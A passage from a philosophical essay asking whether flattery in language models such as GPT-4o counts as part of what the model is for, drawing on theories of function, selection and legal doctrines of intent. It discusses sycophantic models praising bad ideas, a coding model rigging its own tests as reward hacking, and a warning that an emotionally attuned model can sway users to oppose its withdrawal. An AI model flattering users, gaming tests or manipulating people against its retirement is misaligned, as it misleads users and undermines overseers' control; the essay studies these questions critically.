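Some of these people had evidently been using GPT-4o for comfort. Neander and Artiga both let users confer functions, so on their theories comforting these people was one of the model's functions, at least when they used it. Artiga also requires control, which slightly complicates the case, because users could choose the model and steer the conversation but couldn't stop OpenAI from switching it off. They probably had enough control, since a hotel guest can use a shoe brush as a paperweight without being able to stop the hotel from taking it away.

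Other complaints were less about warmth. Lai found that posts mentioning a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely as the rest to use the language of rights (27.7% against 14.9%), but not clearly more likely to express attachment. Someone can object to losing a product without notice even if they had no unusual use for it.

OpenAI probably also gave GPT-4o's warmth some function. It had repeatedly updated the model's personality and presumably wanted it to be pleasant to talk to, but it resisted heavy emotional reliance on the model. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) studies 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and describes the company's conduct over the same period. OpenAI listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements. In September 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the system might switch to a different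 model when a conversation became sensitive or emotional, regardless of which model the user had selected.

Using GPT-4o as a substitute for a therapist was therefore a little like drying washing on a fire escape. Many people did it, and it met a real need, but OpenAI discouraged it. The users' purpose could give the model a function in their own lives without changing the standard OpenAI had to meet.

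Users who wanted warmth did not necessarily want flattery either. A kind and truthful model can comfort someone who has had a terrible day. It is also hard to use a model for flattery itself, because people usually value praise less once they know it is undeserved. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes the model's style as "people-pleasing", and some of the people who missed its warmth may have missed its praise instead. But if they went to it for comfort, flattery was at most one way it comforted them.

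### Why OpenAI brought the model back

OpenAI (2026) said in January that it had restored GPT-4o because some paying subscribers wanted more time to move tasks such as creative brainstorming to another model and preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth". If this is accurate, warmth was one of the company's reasons for restoring the model, and it was a retained effect from August 2025.

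Warmth also passes the malfunction test fairly well after that date. If a bug had made the restored GPT-4o curt, subscribers who had chosen it for its warmth could reasonably have reported a fault, because OpenAI had brought it back partly to give them that warmth. If the model had stayed warm but stopped praising foolish business plans, some users might have complained, but the change would have been an improvement under OpenAI's own guidelines.

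A less generous interpretation is that OpenAI was like the frightened farmer. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports a researcher's warning that a model optimised for emotional attunement can influence people to oppose its withdrawal. If OpenAI wanted only to end the uproar, GPT-4o's warmth protected the model roughly as the buzzing protected the hornet. OpenAI would probably have said it was listening to its customers either way, so its explanation doesn't rule this out.

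OpenAI's next steps are better evidence. It said the feedback had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and it gave users a "Friendly" style and controls for warmth and enthusiasm. A company that tolerated warmth only out of fear of its customers would have little reason to offer them more of it. OpenAI seems to have wanted warmth in its products, even if the protests had forced it to recognise how much some customers valued it.

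OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, saying that these improvements were in place and that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. Fortune (2026) put this at about 100,000 people. Some of them protested that the newer models had guardrails discouraging the kind of relationship they had with GPT-4o. OpenAI had therefore tried to keep GPT-4o's warmth in the newer models while discouraging companionship.

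We would expect OpenAI to behave this way if it had kept GPT-4o because of its warmth and in spite of its flattery. But by February the model had so few daily users that OpenAI gave up little by retiring it. Retiring it while it still brought in a large share of subscriptions would have been much stronger evidence that OpenAI wasn't keeping it for the flattery.

### Finding out why someone kept an effect

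A critic could object that the because-of principle makes functions depend on hidden motives. Two gardens might have the same plants and the same sneezing neighbour, yet the plants would be for annoying the neighbour in only one of them. This makes it hard to find out what the plants are for, but it doesn't show that there is no fact to find. Theories that don't rely on motives have a similar difficulty. Artiga points out that when an object's function comes only from the reasons for copying it, as with the totem pole, the people who use the object may not know its function.

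Motives also affect what people do. If Cal's friend turns up with shears and Cal sends him away, the neighbour has some evidence that Cal wasn't merely tolerating the effect. Similarly, suppose a company tried a cheap remedy for flattery and found that it worked but that users came back less often. If the company then abandoned the remedy, it would have a hard time claiming that it merely tolerated the flattery.

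Working to protect an effect is stronger evidence that a developer keeps it for a purpose than failing to remove it. For example, a developer might restore flattery that an update accidentally removed. Smaller decisions might also reveal a developer's reasons, such as whether to let users turn the flattery off and whether to make that setting hard to find.

When a company advertises that people can rely on its product for some effect, it reveals a motive and also gives them a plan for using the product. Houkes and Vermaas treat such plans as central to function. By offering a "Friendly" style, OpenAI let users choose friendliness and expect to get it, so they could complain that the style didn't work if it turned out to be rude.

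A developer that purposely kept its model telling customers their bad ideas are good would be unlikely to advertise it, because flattery works best on people who take it for an honest opinion. Advertisements that don't mention the flattery are therefore poor evidence that the developer only tolerated it. A record of the remedies the developer tried and rejected would be much more informative.

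## Functions that arise from selection without intention

Suppose a café owner tries a new brand of butter every month and keeps whichever one sells the most toast. Her customers like salt, so after a year she is buying a salty brand. The butter is in her kitchen partly because it is salty, although she has never thought about salt. Flattery might persist in language models for a similar reason. If so, it might have a function, even though tolerating it is not the same as intending it.

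### Functions from past success

In the 1970s the philosopher Larry Wright proposed a definition of function that does not mention intentions. In the version that Godfrey-Smith quotes, the function of X is Z if:

1. X is there because it does Z, and
2. Z is a consequence of X's being there.

Hearts are there because they pump blood, and the pumping is a consequence of their being there. The definition excludes lucky accidents. Eaton repeats Wright's example of a small nut that comes loose in an engine and lands under a screw, where it corrects a badly adjusted valve. The engine runs better, but that is not why the nut is there. A tolerated effect usually fails the first condition too. A light bulb warms the room, but that is not why it is in its socket, even if the owner knows about the heat.

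Boorse's hornet is a problem for this definition, since frightening the farmer explains why it is still there but is not its function. Ruth Millikan's theory is stricter because it usually requires a history of copying. Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, roughly describes two ways for an item to have F as a proper function:

- **Direct:** The item is a copy of earlier items that performed F, and it exists because they did.
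- **Derived:** The item is the product of something that itself has F as a proper function, and that normally performs F by producing items of this kind.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates direct and derived functions with can openers. An ordinary can opener has a direct function because people kept copying earlier ones that opened cans. A new kind of can opener has no such ancestors, but on Millikan's view it has a derived function even if it never opens a can. It gets this function from the inventor's intention, because the function of an intention is to bring about what the person intends.

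Derived functions give little support to the view that a tolerated flaw is a function, since the maker does not intend to produce the flaw. They may even count against that view. Millikan notes that a producing device sometimes works in abnormal conditions and makes items that can't do what they are supposed to do. If a developer's training process has the function of producing honest assistants, a sycophantic model is like a defective can opener from a badly adjusted machine. Direct functions are more promising for the view, since developers may have copied earlier models partly because those models flattered people.

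Beth Preston's theory gives intentions an even smaller role. According to the encyclopedia, she accepts Millikan's direct functions but not the derived ones. She adds system functions, which depend on what a thing contributes to some larger system. A plate's proper function is to hold food, but a plate under a potted plant has the system function of a saucer. Preston agrees that people intend to use plates in these ways. But she argues that they can form such intentions only in a culture that already has plates, so the intentions are not an independent source of functions.

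Flattery could easily have a system function. If it keeps people subscribing, it contributes to the company's business, whatever anyone intended. But having a system function is not enough to make flattery part of what the model is for. Millikan points out that clouds have the role of producing rain in the water cycle but have no purpose. Artiga adds that an item that can't make its contribution has no system function, so it can't malfunction.

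Sociologists also recognise functions that nobody intended. In *Manifest and Latent Functions*, Merton (1957) divides effects that help a person or group to adapt into manifest functions, which people intend, and latent functions, which they neither intend nor recognise. His example of a latent function comes from the Hopi rain ceremonies, which do not change the weather but bring scattered members of the group together and may strengthen its identity. Artiga gives the example of a totem pole that has the same effect. He argues that this effect is a function of totem poles because it explains why people have kept making them.

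Strictly, a tolerated flaw is neither a manifest function in Merton's sense, because its maker doesn't intend it, nor a latent one, because its maker has recognised it. But Merton's categories are not really about tolerance. He thinks that people's motives can vary independently of the functions of what they do, and that whether an effect is a function depends on whether it helps someone.

### Selection of a trait and selection for it

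Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, so both traits became common as hearts did. Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, says that there was selection *of* both traits but probably selection *for* only one. There is selection for a trait if having it causes organisms to reproduce more successfully. Pumping blood did this, and thumping only accompanied it.

A sorting toy illustrates the same point. Sober discussed one in an earlier book, and quotes a rough retelling by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. In Fodor's version, someone pours round and square marbles into a filter with round holes. All the round marbles happen to be red, and none of the square ones are. Only red marbles fall through, but the filter selects for shape, not colour, since a round green marble would have fallen through too.

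In *What Darwin Got Wrong*, Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini argued that there can't be selection for one trait and not another if exactly the same organisms have both. They accepted that we can separate causes in other cases. If whisky with ice makes you tipsy, you can try each on its own to find out which is responsible. Sober replies that selection for a trait is just another kind of causation, so biologists can run similar tests. For example, they can disable one of two genes that always occur together and see how well the organisms do without it.

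### Flattery in user tests

To apply Sober's distinction, suppose a company has trained four new versions of its model. It shows users pairs of answers, one from a new version and one from the current model, and records how often they prefer each new version's answers. It then releases the version with the highest win rate.

| | Flattering | Plain | Added by flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accurate** | 60% | 52% | 8 points |
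| **Inaccurate** | 47% | 39% | 8 points |

The company releases the accurate and flattering version. Accuracy adds 13 points whether or not the model flatters people, and flattery adds 8 points whether or not the model is accurate, so there is selection for both. The closest competitor is just as accurate but doesn't flatter people, so flattery determines which version the company releases.

At a second company, users care about accuracy but not about flattery:

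| | Flattering | Plain | Added by flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accurate** | 60% | 60% | 0 points |
| **Inaccurate** | 47% | 47% | 0 points |

Suppose that the training data that makes this company's model accurate also makes it flattering. The company has therefore trained only two versions, one accurate and flattering and the other inaccurate and plain. The other two figures are what the two versions it didn't train would have scored. The company releases the flattering version because it scores 60% and the plain one scores 47%. If the company builds its next model from this one, the flattery may persist. But the company has selected only for accuracy, and the flattery came along with it, like the colour of the marbles.

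Flattery could spread even if users slightly disliked it. If flattery subtracted 3 points, the accurate and flattering version would still win 57% to 47%.

The second company can't tell from its two results whether flattery helped. It would have to vary one trait and keep the other fixed, perhaps by editing the compliments out of some answers and testing them again. Ordinary product tests often don't do this. Users reportedly preferred HH, the flattering version of GPT-4o, but HH combined several changes, any of which could explain the preference. The result shows that OpenAI selected a flattering model, but not that there was selection for flattery.

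The covariance that Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia use has a similar limitation. It can predict that a model will endorse users' beliefs more often, even if the endorsing answers earn more reward only because they are also more polite.

### What tolerance contributes

Suppose nobody at the first company has noticed the flattery, while everyone at the second has noticed it and decided to tolerate it. There is selection for flattery at the first company but not at the second. Tolerance is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for an effect to gain a function by selection.

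Tolerance can still help explain why a flaw persists. If the first company noticed the flattery and refused to release the flattering version, the accurate and plain version would win with 52%, and selection for flattery would stop. A company that tolerates flattery allows the selection to continue. Suppose the owner of a radio station hates a song but lets the presenters play it because listeners keep requesting it for its chorus. The owner's tolerance keeps the song on the air, but it doesn't explain why listeners request it.

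People can tolerate an effect for generations without it becoming a function. Eaton gives the example of the Basset Hound, whose long ears breeders first favoured because they trap scent. Few people in the United States still hunt with these dogs, and breeders now keep the ears long mainly because they look cute. Eaton thinks the ears' function has changed as a result. Long ears also let in less air, so they are prone to infection. Breeders have reproduced this weakness along with the ears for as long as the breed has existed, and many of them no doubt know about it, but nobody would say that getting infected is a function of the ears.

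Knowing about the selection can change what a company is doing, however. Suppose the first company sees its table of win rates and has an accurate, plain version ready, but releases the flattering version to gain 8 points. It is then keeping the flattery as a means to approval, not merely tolerating it. The flattery is now a retained effect, and the company's reasons are enough to explain any function the flattery has.

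### Is one release enough?

On Millikan's account, an item has a direct function only if it has ancestors that performed that function. The flattering version that the first company tests may be the first of its kind, and one successful test hardly gives it the required history. Artiga doubts that an effect that occurs only once can be a function if nobody intended it and it does not explain why people reproduced the item.

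But releasing a model does involve copying. If a jam maker holds a tasting and makes a thousand jars from the winning recipe, those jars exist because of how the first one tasted. A company likewise makes many copies of the winning model for its users. Artiga also thinks that reproduction matters more than competition, since an umbrella would have the same function if its design had always been the only one on the market. A defender could therefore say that flattery begins to gain a direct function soon after release.

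The case for treating flattery as a function is stronger if flattery helps one version after another get selected. A series of releases like OpenAI's five major updates to GPT-4o could create such a history of selection, but we would need to know that flattery helped those versions succeed. The April 2025 update is a poor example because OpenAI withdrew it within days.

Another response is to drop the reproduction requirement, as Justin Garson and David Papineau do in a theory that Roloff discusses in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*. On this theory, a trait that develops during one organism's life could gain a function without being a copy of anything. By analogy, a model's habit of flattering people might gain a function during training, because flattering answers earn high rewards and become more frequent.

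Reward hacking would qualify even more easily, since training strengthens a hack for raising the score. But having a role in training is different from being what the finished model is for. Eaton says that an artifact succeeds when people value what it does. If a coding model rigs its own tests, it scores well only because the scoring program wrongly counts the result as working code, and nobody has valued the rigging. Flattery is a stronger candidate for being part of what the model is for, because some users do like it.

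### When developers also train against the effect

Many developers reward answers that users like and separately penalise sycophancy. Suppose the first company subtracts 5 points from the score of any flattering version, without knowing how much flattery adds. The accurate and flattering version scores 55 and still beats the accurate and plain one, which scores 52. With a penalty of 10, it scores 50 and loses. If later models still flatter people a little, perhaps because training can't remove flattery completely, it will have survived despite the company's choices.

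The case with the smaller penalty is harder. The company is trying to reduce flattery, but flattery still helps to explain which version it releases. On Eaton's account, the model may therefore be supposed to flatter people. She would not mean that this is good, because she follows Millikan in holding that a standard can be a measure without being a recommendation. Even so, this standard is an odd one to attribute to a product whose maker deducts points for flattery and would never deduct any for its absence. The Dual-Aspect Theory offers a compromise in which flattery is a marginal function, because it helped to get the model copied but nobody intended it.

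A penalty can also favour flattery that is hard to detect. Suppose a gardener pulls up every weed she recognises. After some years, most of the weeds left in her lettuce bed look like lettuces. Their appearance explains why they are still there, but she does not keep the bed to grow them. Similarly, if a developer's graders catch only obvious flattery, subtle flattery may survive because it escapes the penalty, even though its subtlety does nothing the developer wants.

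### "The purpose of a system is what it does"

Stafford Beer, a management consultant who worked in cybernetics, the study of control and feedback, coined the slogan "the purpose of a system is what it does". If this is true, flattery is one of the purposes of any model that flatters people, whether or not the developer accepted the flattery or even knew about it.

Scott Alexander criticised the slogan in 2025 on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, for implying that the purpose of a cancer hospital is to cure two-thirds of its patients and that the purpose of New York's buses is to emit four billion pounds of carbon dioxide. It would be more natural to say that the hospital is trying to cure everyone but cancer is hard to treat, and that the buses' emissions are a side effect.

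Replying to readers in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID* ("the purpose of a system is what it does"), Alexander argues that purposes should help us predict what people will do. If a hospital that cures two-thirds of its patients were about to start curing 70%, nobody there would try to push the rate back down.

Sober's distinction suggests that the slogan is wrong to treat everything a thing does as part of what it is for. A theory based on selection counts only the effects that help explain why the thing is still there, which excludes the thumping of a heart.

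Many of Alexander's readers defended the more modest idea that if a system keeps failing at its stated purpose and nobody changes it, we should consider whether it is succeeding at a hidden one. Alexander agrees, but says that a hidden purpose is only one possible explanation. Similarly, if flattery persists through many releases, we have reason to investigate whether it helps those models get selected, but it may contribute nothing, like the second company's flattery.

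A commenter called Ersatz offered an interpretation closer to the argument from acceptance. On this view, the people running a system considered its side effects and judged the system worthwhile overall, so the side effects are "as much part of the system's purpose" as the good results. Ersatz goes directly from acceptance to purpose, whereas the argument from acceptance has two steps: an accepted effect is intended (premise 2), and an intended effect is a function (premise 1).

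Alexander replies that this stretches the word "purpose" until it is useless. He imagines a government department that exists to emit as much carbon dioxide as possible through a vast network of pipes, which people sometimes ride motorcycles along. The department and the bus system both emit carbon dioxide and help people travel, but they obviously have different purposes. If every accepted effect were part of a system's purpose, we could not use the word to describe this difference.

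Ersatz's own reasoning also depends on treating the two kinds of effect differently. Suppose a city values its bus service at 10 and counts the harm from emissions as 3. The service is worth 10 − 3 = 7, so the city runs it. The emissions are a reason against running the buses, and cleaner buses would be worth more. The city also considers and accepts the price of fuel, but the buses are not for spending money on fuel. Weighing a drawback and accepting it doesn't make it a purpose, and the same is true when a developer weighs the harm from flattery and releases the model anyway.

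Another commenter, Leah Libresco Sargeant, proposed asking whether the system would happily do the good without the bad. Alexander finds this interesting but worries that people within a system may answer differently. If a charity could help just as many people without paying its chief executive, the board and the donors might be delighted, but the chief executive would not. Theories based on selection avoid this difficulty, because flattery can raise a model's win rate whatever the people at the company want.

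A commenter called Rob argued that anyone who continues a system after learning its results tacitly accepts those results as its real purpose. He compared this to a joke about a man whose outdoor cats keep getting eaten by coyotes. Each time, the man gets another cat from the shelter, and a neighbour tells him that he is just feeding shelter cats to coyotes.

The neighbour has a point, because the man knows what will happen to the next cat and should keep it indoors. But he gets each cat because he wants a pet, and he would be glad if the coyotes left. A developer that releases one flattering model after another deserves similar criticism, and it can't excuse itself by repeating that its models are supposed to be honest. The criticism would be fair even if flattery had never won the developer any users.

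## How the law treats a maker's knowledge of an effect

Judges and regulators often have to decide whether someone who knew an effect would follow also intended it. The answer can determine whether a killing is murder, or whether a company needs approval to sell a product. Some legal rules come close to premise 2, which says that a designer who knowingly accepts an effect intends it, while others require much more than knowledge.

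### Purpose, knowledge and virtual certainty

The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, published the *Model Penal Code* in 1962 as a pattern for state criminal laws. Under the Code, a person can be at fault for a result in four ways:

- **Purposely:** It is the person's "conscious object" to cause the result.
- **Knowingly:** The person is aware that their conduct is "practically certain" to cause it.
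- **Recklessly:** The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk of it.
- **Negligently:** The person should be aware of such a risk.

The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission's *Second Draft of Report No. 2* gives an example of knowledge without purpose. A children's rights advocate blows up a factory that relies on child labour. The advocate is practically certain that the explosion will kill the night guard, but would prefer not to injure the guard.

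In the Code, "intentionally" and "designed" both mean purposely. By these definitions premise 2 is false, since the advocate knowingly kills the guard but does not intend to. The advocate gains little from this, because recklessness is usually enough for guilt under the Code when a law doesn't specify a state of mind. The Code's drafters could therefore define intention narrowly without letting people escape punishment for harm they foresaw.

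English law defines intention more widely for murder, which requires an intention to kill or to cause really serious injury. The leading case is the House of Lords decision in *Regina v. Woollin* (1998). Woollin lost his temper and threw his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, fracturing his skull and killing him. The prosecution accepted that Woollin had not wanted to cause serious injury. The trial judge told the jury that they could still find that he intended serious injury if he had realised there was a "substantial risk" of causing it, and they convicted him of murder.

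In *R v Woollin*, the House of Lords replaced the conviction with one for manslaughter because the trial judge had blurred the line between intention and recklessness. The proper instruction came from an earlier case, *Nedrick*, which the House of Lords quoted with one word changed. Under that instruction, jurors may not find the necessary intention unless they are sure that death or serious injury was a virtual certainty, barring some unforeseen intervention, and that the defendant appreciated this.

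Lord Steyn, who gave the main judgment, said the effect of this instruction is that "a result foreseen as virtually certain is an intended result". This is close to Bentham's oblique intention, but Bentham also included merely likely consequences. Steyn's reading supports premise 2 for effects that the designer is sure will follow.

But Lord Steyn said that he was discussing murder, and that "intent" need not have precisely the same meaning throughout the criminal law. The wording of the instruction is also weaker than his description of it. It forbids jurors to find intention without virtual certainty, but does not expressly require them to find it when the defendant foresaw the result. Lawyers still argue about whether such foresight is a kind of intention or only strong evidence of it.

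English judges had previously tried lower thresholds, with poor results. In *Hyam*, decided in the 1970s, a woman had burnt down a romantic rival's house, killing the rival's children. Three of the five Law Lords upheld her murder conviction, but each used a different test. One required her to know that death or serious injury was highly probable, another that it was probable, and the third that there was a serious risk of it.

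Lord Steyn also considered a terrorist whose bomb kills a member of the bomb disposal team. The terrorist may not have foreseen this death as virtually certain, so the test might rule out murder. Lord Steyn thought this was acceptable because a jury could still convict the terrorist of manslaughter, and the judge could impose a life sentence. That is a good reason for drawing the line where he did, but it concerns sentencing rather than what the terrorist was trying to do.

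### Reconciling oneself to a result

German law has the closest match to premise 2. Davaanyam, Wolff and Khalaf, in *Developments in German Criminal Law*, explain that it recognises three forms of intent. In the first, the offender's main purpose is to bring about the result. In the second, the offender is almost certain that the result will follow. The third, *dolus eventualis* or conditional intent, requires neither purpose nor certainty.

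Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) explained conditional intent to kill in a judgment about a street race, published in a law journal as *Zur Bedeutung der Eigengefährdung für das Vorliegen von bedingtem Tötungsvorsatz* (2020). The offender must recognise death as a possible and not entirely remote consequence, and must either approve of it or at least reconcile himself to it for the sake of some other goal. He can reconcile himself to a death even if he is indifferent to it or does not want it. If he instead trusts seriously, and not just vaguely, that nobody will die, he is guilty only of conscious negligence.

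Two drivers met at a red light shortly after midnight on 1 February 2016 and ended up racing along a main shopping street in central Berlin. One of them, whom the court calls H, was behind and knew that he could win only by accelerating as hard as he could. He saw that the next light was red and that he had no view of the street crossing from the right. He could still have braked, but he entered the junction at 160 to 170 km/h, where the limit was 50, and killed a man who was driving through on green.

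The BGH upheld H's conviction for murder. It overturned the other driver's conviction, mainly because the lower court had not shown that the two men shared a plan that included killing anyone.

H's lawyers argued that he could hardly have accepted a crash for the sake of winning, because he wanted to win and could do so only if he didn't crash. A critic of premise 2 might make the same argument. The BGH was not persuaded, since H had raised the risk as far as he could in order to win. H then complained to Germany's constitutional court, the BVerfG, which declined to take up the case in *2 BvR 1404/20* (2022) and found the established definition of conditional intent compatible with the constitution. The trial court had accepted that H could gain nothing from the other driver's death, but it thought this showed only that the death was indifferent or even unwelcome to him, not that he had failed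 to accept it.

An effect can therefore count as intended in German law even if the person doesn't want it and has no use for it, which is the position of a developer that tolerates a flaw. *The Fault Element in the History of German Criminal Theory* describes an older case in which robbers strangled a man with a leather belt to make him easier to tie up. They thought he might die and considered this extremely unwelcome, but they continued, and the BGH held that they had killed him with conditional intent.

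The timing of the offender's state of mind also matters. When the BGH restated the definition in *4 StR 350/23* (2024), another case about a car race, it looked at what he was thinking while he believed he could still prevent the death. For a developer, the equivalent moment is before release, when it can still withhold the model.

If we apply these categories to AI, OpenAI's decision to bring back GPT-4o in August 2025 looks like conditional intent, because the company already knew that the model was sycophantic. The April 2025 update looks more like negligence, at least by OpenAI's account. However, flattering people is not a crime, and the BGH was defining intent to kill.

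The three systems give different names to the same states of mind:

| The person... | Model Penal Code | English law of murder | German law |
|---|---|---|---|
| aims at the death | Purpose | Intention | First-degree intent |
| is practically certain of it but doesn't want it | Knowledge | Intention, if the jury finds it | Second-degree intent |
| thinks it quite possible and reconciles himself to it | Recklessness | Not intention | Conditional intent |
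| thinks it possible but seriously trusts it won't happen | Recklessness | Not intention | Conscious negligence |

The third row describes H. If he had run the same race in London with the same beliefs and the same goal, he would not have intended to kill under the test in *Woollin* unless he was virtually certain of causing death or serious injury.

Much of the difference comes from the alternatives available to a court. Davaanyam and colleagues explain that German law has no category of recklessness between intent and negligence, and punishes only intentional conduct unless a statute says otherwise. If the court had found that H did not intend the death, it could have convicted him only of a much less serious crime. *The Fault Element in the History of German Criminal Theory* points out that English and American courts can use a narrower notion of indirect intention because they can treat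 other cases as recklessness. It also notes that French lawyers use a similar term, *dol éventuel*, for a separate kind of fault that they do not count as intention.

Several German scholars would like Germany to adopt something like the legal category of recklessness. Drivers like H might then no longer count as intending to kill, even though nothing about the drivers would have changed.

### Off-label prescriptions

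Drug regulation is closer than murder trials to the question of what a product is for, because a product's legal status in the United States can depend on its "intended use". A company that sells a drug for a use that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) hasn't approved may be breaking the law, but doctors often prescribe approved drugs for other purposes. If a company sells a drug for epilepsy and learns that doctors are giving it to people with migraines, this raises the question of whether treating migraines has become one of the uses the company intends.

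The FDA answered this in *Regulations Regarding "Intended Uses"* (Federal Register, 2021). The Washington Legal Foundation's *The FDA's Intended Use Regulations Should Not Restrict Actions* (2022) quotes the key clause, under which the FDA would not regard a firm as intending an unapproved new use "based solely on that firm's knowledge" that health care providers were prescribing or using the product that way. The FDA therefore would not conclude that the epilepsy company intends its drug to treat migraines just because the company has read about the prescriptions and continues to sell the drug.

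This goes against premise 2, but the word "solely" matters because a firm's knowledge can still be part of the evidence for an intended use. Skadden's *FDA's Final Rule on Intended Use* (2021) notes that the FDA kept older wording under which it can consider whether people use a product, with the firm's knowledge, for a purpose the firm neither labels nor advertises it for. Other evidence includes what the firm tells customers and how it designs and distributes the product. If the epilepsy company started making a small tablet in the dose people take for migraines, its knowledge of the prescriptions would help explain why.

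Some companies wanted the FDA to look only or mainly at promotional claims. The FDA refused and quoted four Supreme Court justices, who had pointed out that the statute "does not use the word 'claimed'; it uses the word 'intended'". That distinction seems right about intention in general, since a company can want people to use its product in a way it never mentions.

The FDA also had practical reasons to be careful about how it treated a manufacturer's knowledge. Reed Smith's *FDA Clarifies Evidence and Knowledge Requirements in Intended Use Final Rule* explains that, under different wording, a company that learned of an off-label use would have had to add it to the label and stop selling the product until the FDA approved the new use. Patients with epilepsy could have lost access to their drug because doctors were also prescribing it for migraines.

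The clause is about uses that other people find for a product. It doesn't deal with side effects, and nobody takes an epilepsy drug to get those. The clause therefore fits the use of GPT-4o as a companion better than it fits flattery. OpenAI knew that some people were using the model this way. By the FDA's reasoning, knowing this would not by itself make companionship an intended use, but offering a "Friendly" style would be some evidence that OpenAI intended people to use its models for friendly conversation.

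### What cigarettes were for

In 1996 the FDA concluded that cigarettes were devices for delivering a drug, nicotine. The law covers products that their makers intend to affect the structure or function of the body, and cigarette companies did not advertise nicotine as a drug. The FDA therefore had to show in some other way that they intended its effects, which include addiction, stimulation, relaxation and weight control. It relied on three kinds of evidence:

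- The effects were so widely known that any reasonable manufacturer would have foreseen them.
- Most people who smoked did so largely to get these effects.
- The companies' own statements, research and conduct showed that they had designed cigarettes to deliver active doses of nicotine.

The first ground resembles premise 2 but is in one way broader, since it would apply even to a manufacturer that had failed to notice what nicotine does. The second depends on the purposes of users, and many intentionalist theories allow users to confer functions. The third is the best evidence about the makers, because a company that works out how much nicotine a cigarette should deliver is doing what Bratman would expect of someone who intends the effect.

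Lung cancer shows that the first ground, foreseeability, establishes little by itself. By 1996 it was well known that smoking causes cancer, so manufacturers could foresee cancer as easily as addiction. But nobody smoked in order to get cancer, and any company would have been delighted to find a way to make its cigarettes harmless. The FDA did not argue that cigarettes were for causing cancer. If foreseeing an effect were enough to make it part of what a product is for, that argument would have been as good as the one about nicotine.

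The tobacco companies sued, and in 2000 the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 against the FDA in *FDA v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp.* The majority held that Congress had not given the agency power over tobacco products as companies ordinarily sold them. If cigarettes were drug devices, the FDA would have had to ban them as unsafe, but Congress had passed several laws that assumed people would keep buying tobacco. The majority did not reject the FDA's finding about intention.

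The Federal Register notes that the majority declined to decide whether a product can have an intended use that its maker doesn't claim for it, while the four dissenters thought it can. In 2009 Congress gave the FDA power over tobacco by creating a separate category of "tobacco product", so the question no longer had to be settled for cigarettes. The case is therefore not a precedent for either side of the argument from acceptance, but the FDA's evidence is still a good model for anyone investigating flattery.

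### "Because of" and "in spite of"

In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court distinguished acting because of an effect from acting in spite of it. A Massachusetts law put military veterans ahead of all other qualified applicants for certain government jobs. More than 98% of the state's veterans were men, so the law kept many women out of good posts, an effect legislators almost certainly foresaw. Helen Feeney, who had repeatedly lost jobs to veterans with lower marks, argued that the state was discriminating against women.

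The Court ruled against her, holding that a discriminatory purpose requires more than awareness of the consequences. The legislature must have "selected or reaffirmed" a policy at least partly because of its adverse effects on a group. "Reaffirmed" covers decisions to keep something that already exists, as when a developer leaves a flaw in place. The distinction is essentially the one between keeping an effect for a purpose and merely tolerating it.

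The Court treated foresight as relevant to intent. It said that when a harmful effect is inevitable, there is a strong and reasonable inference that the legislature wanted it. In Feeney's case, however, the Court thought the other evidence defeated that inference. The effect on women was an almost unavoidable result of helping veterans, which the Court considered a legitimate aim. The inference would be stronger if the state could have helped veterans equally well without excluding women.

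Feeney's critics may fairly say that this makes it too hard for victims of discrimination to win. Two justices dissented, and someone could agree with them that Massachusetts treated women unjustly while accepting that its legislators mainly wanted to reward veterans.

### Selling to people who will misuse the product

In *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court dealt with a company that knew about a harmful effect and made money from the people responsible. Cox provides internet access to about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, it received 163,148 notices linking its subscribers' connections to illegal copying of music and other works. Sony and other copyright owners sued Cox for continuing to serve these subscribers, and a jury awarded them $1 billion.

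Critics of AI companies would find the evidence familiar. Cox banned copyright infringement in its contracts, sent warnings and suspended accounts. But it permanently cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement, compared with hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Sony also cited messages in which employees were unwilling to act on the notices because they wanted to protect revenue. Cox replied that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the infringement it knew about.

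The Court ruled unanimously for Cox. In an opinion that seven justices joined, it held that a provider is liable for users' infringement only if it intended people to use the service for infringement. A copyright owner can prove this in two ways:

- **Inducement:** The provider actively encouraged people to infringe, as some file-sharing companies did when they marketed their software for that purpose.
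- **Tailoring:** The service has no substantial or commercially significant use apart from infringement. The Betamax video recorder failed this test because people could use it to record a television programme and watch it later.

A provider is not liable merely because it knows about copyright infringement and does too little to stop it. Ochoa (2026) observes in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that the majority seems to have abandoned an older test, under which a company could be liable if it knew about infringement and materially contributed to it.

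The Court's requirement closely resembles the narrower version of premise 1, under which an artifact's function depends on the effect its maker intends people to use it for. The Court's two kinds of proof also resemble evidence that philosophers use. Encouraging infringement gives people a plan for using the service, and a service that has no other use was probably made for infringement.

The evidence about revenue shows why it matters what a company is paid for. Cox's subscribers paid for internet access, whether or not they copied music illegally, and a lower court had already found that Cox did not profit directly from the infringement. Cox may therefore have kept the infringing subscribers because they paid their bills, despite what they did online. A developer whose users stay because the model flatters them is in a different position, since the flattery brings in the money.

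Copyright owners might object that the two kinds of proof are too restrictive. A company could advertise its service for family photographs while privately hoping that people will use it for piracy, and neither kind of proof would show that intention. The Court said it was reluctant to expand liability beyond its earlier decisions when Congress had not done so. This may be a good reason for judges to limit the proof they accept, but someone asking what the service is for has no such reason to ignore an email that reveals the company's intention.

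### Intended purpose and manipulation in AI law

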